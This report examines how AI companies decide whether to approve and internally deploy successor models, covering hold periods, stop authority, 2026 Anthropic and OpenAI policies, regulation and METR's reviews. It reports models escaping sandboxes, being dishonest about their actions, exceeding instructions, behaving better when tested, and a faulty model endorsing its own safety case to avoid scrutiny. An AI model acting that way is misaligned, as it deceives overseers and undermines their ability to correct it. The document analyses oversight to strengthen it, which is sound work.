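| 6 | 336 | 364 | 424 | 369 |

From the fourth model on, the company finishes the next model before the team gives its verdict on the current one. By the time the team reports on the sixth model, the company has finished three more, so a refusal could mean withdrawing four models at once. Hiring a second team would shorten the queue, but a 60-day review would still take longer than the interval between models. The company will be tempted to shorten the review instead.

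Even in the first row, if the company uses each model as soon as it is finished, the first model spends 60 days working on the second before anyone knows whether it is fit to do so.

The remedy is a hold period, a fixed wait between completing a model and using it for a stated purpose, in this case building the next model. Research continues with the previous model in the meantime, so the company loses less time than the length of the hold. If the old model makes research twice as fast as people alone and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast, a 60-day hold yields the equivalent of 120 days of unaided human work instead of 150. The new model can make up the missing 30 days of work in 12 days, so giving reviewers 60 days sets the company back by only 12, provided that the old model can do the same kinds of work.

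### Whether silence means consent

If a hold period runs out before anyone has decided, the change can either go ahead or stay blocked. US drug regulation uses both rules. A company may generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects, but it needs the agency's explicit approval to sell the drug.

If a laboratory treats reviewers' silence as consent, the requests that go through unreviewed will tend to be the hardest ones, because they take the longest to assess. Proposers also gain by submitting long requests when reviewers are busy. Silence on a proposed successor should therefore count as refusal, which gives proposers a reason to supply clear evidence early.

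If an unanswered request counts as refused, an approver can block a good model by ignoring it. The company can limit this by requiring reasons for a refusal and by passing requests that miss the deadline to a second approver with the same power to refuse. The training run does not start while the request is unanswered. Steps that reduce risk, such as stopping a run or returning to the last approved model, should not have to wait for approval.

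### Who can stop a run

A large training run can last months, and people learn things during it that nobody knew when they approved it. The company therefore needs someone with the authority to stop the run.

It makes sense to let any on-call staff member pause a run, but require the original approvers to agree before it restarts. Teams save intermediate versions of a model during training, so a pause loses little work. Ten mistaken pauses of six hours each would add less than 3% to a 90-day run. Restarting before a real problem is resolved could do much more damage, and the team with the deadline is badly placed to judge whether it has been resolved.

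OpenAI has proposed something similar for reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, live monitoring would alert an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run before it leads to harm. People can correct a mistaken pause the next morning, as they can an AI approver's mistaken refusal.

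The stop has to work without help from the model in training or from agents built on it. Staff should also practise using it, and nobody should suffer for a false alarm. An employee who expects to have to justify herself to an angry team may wait for more evidence before using the stop.

### Staged use and what can be undone

A company can expand its use of a successor in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

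Internal deployment ranges from answering a programmer's question to approving the code for another model. A company could divide it further and make a separate decision before each step.

| Stage | What the successor may do | What the company must undo if it made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | Attempt tests without network access | Set the model aside |
| Advice | Comment on other people's and agents' work | Recheck decisions that relied on the comments |
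| Proposals | Write code and training data for existing approvers to judge | Find and recheck all of that work |
| Approval | Decide on one stated class of changes | Recheck every change it approved and whatever inherited them |

Reversal takes more work as time passes, as well as with each stage. If a successor writes 300 changes a day and the company discovers a fault after 40 days, people have 12,000 changes to recheck, which takes 4,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

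Going back to an earlier model is the easiest part. The company needs the old weights, the software that runs them and enough computers. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI hoped to keep the underlying base model and train it again, so it could reject the later training without starting over, but any fault in the base model would have remained.

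An old model may also no longer be able to do the job. After half a year, the company's code may have become too complicated for it, and staff may have forgotten how they worked before. Switching back for a day every few months would show whether the company can still operate with the old model.

Some effects remain after the company restores the old weights. If someone steals the new model's weights, the company cannot recall the copies. If the model has deleted a customer's files or broken into another firm's computers, withdrawing it doesn't repair the damage. If it has already helped train a successor, the company has to hold that successor back and test it, and perhaps retrain it. The company therefore has to decide on security and outside access before the step that could cause such harm, which for theft means before the weights exist.

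### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic gave security as one reason for delaying its next large training run. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's plans on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down enough to steer safely. The essay describes steps Anthropic is taking on its own and proposals for a law.

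The first voluntary step was to delay pretraining, the long opening phase in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic had planned to begin this phase of its next model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could work on the model's alignment and on the security around its weights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

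The second is a trial hold period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow over time. In the example above, where a review takes 60 days, a 14-day hold would still leave 46 days when an unreviewed model could work on its successor. The hold is long enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to investigate a strange result or design a new test.

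Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. This is reasonable because the new model may be the best tool available for finding its own faults or fixing the company's defences. But the boundary is hard to draw. For example, finding a better way for a weak model to supervise a strong one counts as safety research, and it may also make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides what is exempt. The company could answer part of this objection by logging every exempt use, having someone outside the research team classify it, and keeping its results out of the next training recipe until the hold ends.

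Tech Trenches also points out that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor any evidence of when the run will start. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is some reason to believe the delay is real, but it also means that part of the November announcement was not new.

Forecasts suggest that these measures would slow AI development only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,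 though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

If a hold is meant to let people finish a review, it doesn't matter that it has little effect on the overall pace, but this is a serious objection if the hold is meant to gain years for safety research. Amodei seems to want both. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier essay on the value of "an extra year or two" and his comparison of the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor.

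The law that Amodei proposes would go further in five ways:

- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
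- Outside evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

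The government's power to block internal training and use would matter most for successors, because everyone else described so far who could refuse is inside the company that wants the model.

### OpenAI's safety cases and capability limits

OpenAI puts its main requirement earlier in the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

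For example, a safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The team would support the claim by describing the barriers, reporting the results of attempts to get through them, and giving evidence that monitoring would detect a failure. A reviewer could then challenge one part of the argument, perhaps by showing that nobody had tested a new tool. Without the safety case, she would first have to work out why the team thinks the run is safe.

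Such a requirement makes refusal the default, because a team without an adequate case cannot continue. Its strength depends on who judges the case and whether that person can say no. When OpenAI published its guidelines, they covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal and external deployment. Anthropic's wait begins after training, so the two companies' measures would complement each other.

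OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that the first threshold would prioritise monitorability, meaning how reliably others can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

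To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute, but results depend on the text and on how each company divides it into tokens. Reinforcement learning or better tools can also make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss a dangerous successor.

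### How voluntary limits have held up

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to pause would have mattered most under that kind of competitive pressure.

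Nine months later, Anthropic announced a delay that no rule required. OpenAI has also stopped work at some disadvantage to itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another containment failure.

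These episodes are good evidence that a laboratory can stop when its leaders want to, but weaker evidence about what happens when leaders and reviewers disagree. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed visible failures, and a successor with a hidden fault may not fail visibly. Looser commitments may have an advantage, because companies may try a practice that they would not dare to promise forever, and legislators can then copy it. But until a law exists, a company can remove its own rule.

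### What the law requires before release

The main US laws on frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers with revenue of about $500 million or more (Frazier 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*).

SB 53 covers some decisions made before release. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If it violates its own framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with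 a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic wrote a hold period into its framework, California could therefore enforce it, but only until Anthropic removed it.

New York's law is similar and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires a regulator's approval before a company trains a successor or lets it write code. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* welcomed such state laws in June 2026 but argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

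The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for that category, which can happen before training ends. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It is less clear whether providers' duties cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Act mainly regulates models on the market, but Recital 97 says that those with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

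Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks and to respond to warnings. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder suit to proceed against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no process for overseeing food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. In 2021, a lower court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. For an AI company, approving a successor system could plausibly count as a central risk. Shareholders would still have to show bad faith, which is difficult, and a board that considered the warnings but decided badly would probably not be liable.

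Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives them legal room to delay a profitable model. The public cannot sue if they go ahead, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the duty. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the parent foundation's board can halt a release, according to the Delaware attorney general's 2025 statement on the company's restructuring. But the company can start using a successor internally long before release.

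The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it has no legal force. Its main practical effect may be to make it harder for directors to claim that they had not been told about a risk.

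### The dispute over slowing down

Some opponents of delay argue that it hands the lead to less careful developers. The figures make this a real concern even for modest measures. Gould and Bostock's model implies that a 60-day wait would set a developer back about four months in all. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding the Mythos model back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company with a lead of that size could lose most of it if no one else waited. A law that applied to every US laboratory would prevent any of them from gaining on the others this way, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI making much the same case for shared standards. The law would not bind foreign developers, which is why Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China.

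Others doubt that regulators can write good standards yet. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also on the blog thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports but says it is not obvious how to specify one that a determined company could not game. Given the state of the science, Lifland expects decisions about which models to block to be contested, but he would still give the government the power to block them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, but companies that write their own standards may choose ones they already meet.

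Enforcing a waiting period takes less scientific judgement than ruling on safety, because anyone with access can check a date. The hard part is deciding which models have to wait. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", the regulator needs a fixed baseline to catch a series of small upgrades. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which a regulator can measure without deciding whether a model is safe.

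The opposite criticism is that slowing down is not enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the extra time requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate, resuming slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

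Amodei disagrees mainly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blog thezvi objects that he does not explain how the company would find out that it could not build AI safely. The objection also applies to approving successors, because a promise to stop is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what evidence would trigger it and who would act on it.

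If Lifland is right about the years needed, a hold period of 14 or even 90 days will be too short, and a company with excellent approval procedures could still build something that nobody can control. He nevertheless welcomes Anthropic's trial, partly because it gives the company practice at holding back a finished model.

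## A real case, Anthropic's internal approvals in 2026

Anthropic says it would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. That commitment depends heavily on how it examines its own models. Outsiders can follow this examination unusually closely for 2026 because Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. METR, the nonprofit that measured the company's pace of development, also published reviews of the assessment after seeing some of the private evidence.

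Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out how likely the company thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report is 186 pages long and follows a first one in February.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, is that the models now do so well on the company's best task-based tests that the tests no longer measure much.

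The report also disclosed a model called Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release it, so the most important decision is whether to approve it for internal use.

### The review before internal deployment

Anthropic describes its review before internal deployment in about a page of the report, as part of a long argument about misalignment. The argument works much like a safety case and has eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that the expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about, present across all of a model's behaviour, is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. But it considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment were severe and unknown, so the argument there depends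 mostly on such misalignment being rare.

Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that it is rare:

| Evidence | How unlikely it makes severe unknown misalignment, in Anthropic's view |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
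| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

Four moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if each could fail independently of the others. If the models recognise tests and behave better during them, the alignment assessment will be too favourable, and the company's experience with earlier models might be too, since much of it also comes from tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations and acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reviewer at this gate should ask how much of the conclusion would still hold if two of the four pieces of evidence failed together.

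Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk also relies partly on ordinary code review. The company lists reviews of pull requests among its "blocking interventions", alongside the security of model weights and the isolation of models during training. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the report's statement that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production. Since an automated Claude reviewer also reads changes before they merge, this safeguard depends partly on the kind of system it is supposed to restrain. The reviewer's detection rate, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, concerns accidental faults. Code that a misaligned model wrote to look innocent would probably be harder to catch.

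A reviewer also needs evidence that each safeguard is switched on. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that screen conversations, to stop anyone getting help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on 133 million chats by Anthropic's contractors. The February report came out during that period, so the people who assessed the risk then were relying on a safeguard that was partly off. Anthropic later revised its rating of that risk for the earlier period. Reviewers could have found the gap at any time by checking logs for whether the classifiers had screened those chats, but not by reading a description of how the classifiers worked.

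To Anthropic's credit, outsiders know about this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, praises the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose.

Outsiders can do little to make Anthropic keep the review, though. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, that the compliance framework Anthropic adopted to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a state that can penalise a company for breaking its own framework would have little basis for penalising Anthropic if it dropped the review.

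### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment. The review fills a section of about two pages, after Anthropic's own overall verdict on the risk. Claude's role was to recommend; Anthropic issued the assessment in its own name and is responsible for it. Anthropic's most capable models were already in wide internal use when the report appeared, and an objection from Claude could have changed that only if a person had acted on it.

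Keeping Claude in an advisory role was sensible because the assessment is about Claude. A model can still find many flaws in an argument about itself. It can read 186 pages quickly and notice that a test cited for one model was run on an older one, that two figures are inconsistent, or that a claim about every use of a model is based on evidence from only one kind of use. People can check these findings without trusting Claude. Claude can also give its advice before the decision, when the company can still easily act on it.

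Its approval is worth much less. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Claude has a severe hidden fault. A sound Claude would endorse the safety argument 80% of the time and raise a serious objection otherwise. A faulty one that wanted to avoid closer inspection would endorse it 95% of the time. After an endorsement, the chance of a fault is

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 0.024.

On these invented numbers, the endorsement raises the estimated chance of a hidden fault from 2% to 2.4%. If both kinds of Claude endorsed the argument equally often, the chance would stay at 2%. The endorsement is reassuring only if a faulty model would be less likely than a sound one to give it, which is hard to establish for a fault nobody has found.

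Even a sound Claude may write a favourable review with a few minor criticisms because it is too agreeable or has learned that reviewers are expected to find something. Planted faults would help detect this too. Engineers could replace a test result in the assessment with one that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and count how often Claude notices. They should run the review several times and publish every result, so that the company can't publish only the most flattering one.

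### METR's reviews

METR had already shown that an outside reader could change one of these reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* alongside the original review. The update lists the private evidence METR's reviewers could draw on from earlier work, including a draft of an internal review at Anthropic and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

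METR published two reviews of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the argument about misalignment. They call their review relatively lightweight. Because they had only the company's internal version of the report and not the underlying evidence, they could judge whether the argument was coherent but not whether it was accurate. They questioned some of the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

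METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further, because METR was also studying Anthropic's internal data at the time. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
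| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research |
| Evidence METR saw | Internal version of the report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's rights before publication | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact non-public information |
| METR's verdict on catastrophic risk | Low | Low, but the early warning threshold may have been crossed |

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an edited podcast, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely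 too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

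The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. If the estimate has a typical error of 0.2 in either direction, there is about a 44% chance that the true factor exceeds 2. But it matters which side of the threshold Anthropic places itself on, because by the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. It aims to have the comprehensive records needed for this monitoring by 1 January 2027. If the models crossed the threshold in July, they did so more than five months before that date.

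The threshold is supposed to give warning before the danger arrives, so METR could think, without contradiction, that the models had passed it and that the risk was still low. A company that waits until its models have probably crossed the threshold will often act late. It could decide in advance to treat the threshold as crossed once its own staff find that plausible. The safeguards would then sometimes start too early, which costs money and slows research, but the company wants them anyway.

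Anthropic also revised this threshold between its two reports. A revision can make a threshold stricter or looser, and the old one may have been badly defined. But Anthropic set the threshold, changed it and then judged whether it had been crossed, so METR's access to the private estimate was an important check.

### Too late for the next two models

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's dates for when Anthropic trained its recent unreleased models. Together with the publication dates, these dates show how the outside reviews fitted into development.

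| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Training of Model 2 ends |
| 15 July | Last day covered by the Risk Report |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report |
| August–September | Training of Model 3 ends |
| September–October | Training of Model 4 ends |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review on misalignment |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review on automated research |

METR's second verdict came 113 days after the last day the report covered. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models. Even if METR had found the risk from Model 2 unacceptable, its review would have come too late to keep Model 2 from helping with Models 3 and 4. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced later in November would have covered only a small part of that gap.

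People outside Anthropic examined the safety argument only after the decisions it was meant to inform. The delay was not METR's fault, since it began its work at the company two days before the report came out and a careful review takes weeks. For the review to inform those decisions, Anthropic would have had to delay the models, or the reviewers would have had to start before the models were finished.

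### How much AI was speeding up the work

METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews and a study of data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

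Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR between 1.1 and 2.9, and a calculation that included every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

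METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team was uncertain and partly divided. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they do not seem to have been looking for this result.

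Faster progress crosses Anthropic's threshold only if AI is the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taking that guess at face value, AI's contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

or anywhere from 1.4 to 2.44 at the two ends of the confidence interval. That would put Anthropic below the line. However, its researchers were already using AI in the earlier period that serves as the baseline. If AI had sped up their work by 15% then, the total effect compared with no AI at all would be 1.72 × 1.15, or about 1.98. The public evidence is compatible with either side of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, reads her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic has crossed it.

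In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model gave much higher figures for themselves, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much.

For human oversight, how AI speeds up research matters as much as how much it does. Anthropic told METR that AI was helping mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. While a researcher directs the work, she has a chance to notice a bad idea before it reaches any formal check. If agents begin to run whole projects alone, that chance disappears and the formal checks have to catch every bad idea.

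METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times as it learned more.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

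Readers can still question the choice of index or the baseline period. But they cannot check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration because, as 80,000 Hours points out, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. According to Infobae, METR itself acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Outsiders cannot fill the gap with their own data, because the most informative scores come from unreleased models. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

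METR did not see everything either, because Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and the interviews excluded some topics. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected and analyzed data and commented on the work. They were probably best able to explain the data, but an evaluator that depends on the company's own experts may adopt their assumptions without noticing.

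Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had reached them completely independently. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. He promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

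McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish a working recipe for faster research, but a weaker reason to keep the evidence from everyone outside the company except one evaluator. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Following a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the company for what it knows.

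### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match this. McCandlish describes METR's project, which began earlier, as separate from that commitment, but it gives some idea of what embedded evaluators would need in order to do better.

Embedded evaluators would need broad access early enough to use it. Jurkovic and colleagues note that Anthropic's announcement *An update on independent evaluators* describes more access than they had for their October review, and they expect different terms in future. The main advantage of working inside the company is that evaluators can examine the evidence about a new model while the company is still deciding on its internal use, instead of three months later. Evaluators would still have to choose what to look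 at. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while METR's whole team amounted to two and a half people. Embedded evaluators would probably do best to concentrate on the start of large training runs and on internal deployment.

Evaluators' independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them and who can dismiss them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, METR published findings that were awkward for the company, which is good evidence of independence. But Anthropic had invited METR and could decline to do so again. Evaluators would be freer to criticise if they had a fixed term that the company could not end early because of what they wrote.

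The right to publish matters most when evaluators and the company disagree. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. It did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But an unused veto can still affect a review, because authors know which sentences might lead the company to block publication. The November terms were better because METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Embedded evaluators should have at least that right, and the right to say that they advised against a decision, even if the reasons have to stay confidential.

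None of this would let evaluators block a model, a power that Amodei's proposed law would give to the government. Evaluators could still only make recommendations, but a company could give these more force by promising not to use a new model to work on its successor until the evaluators have delivered a written opinion. If the opinion was unfavourable, a named executive would have to answer it in writing before the work could start.
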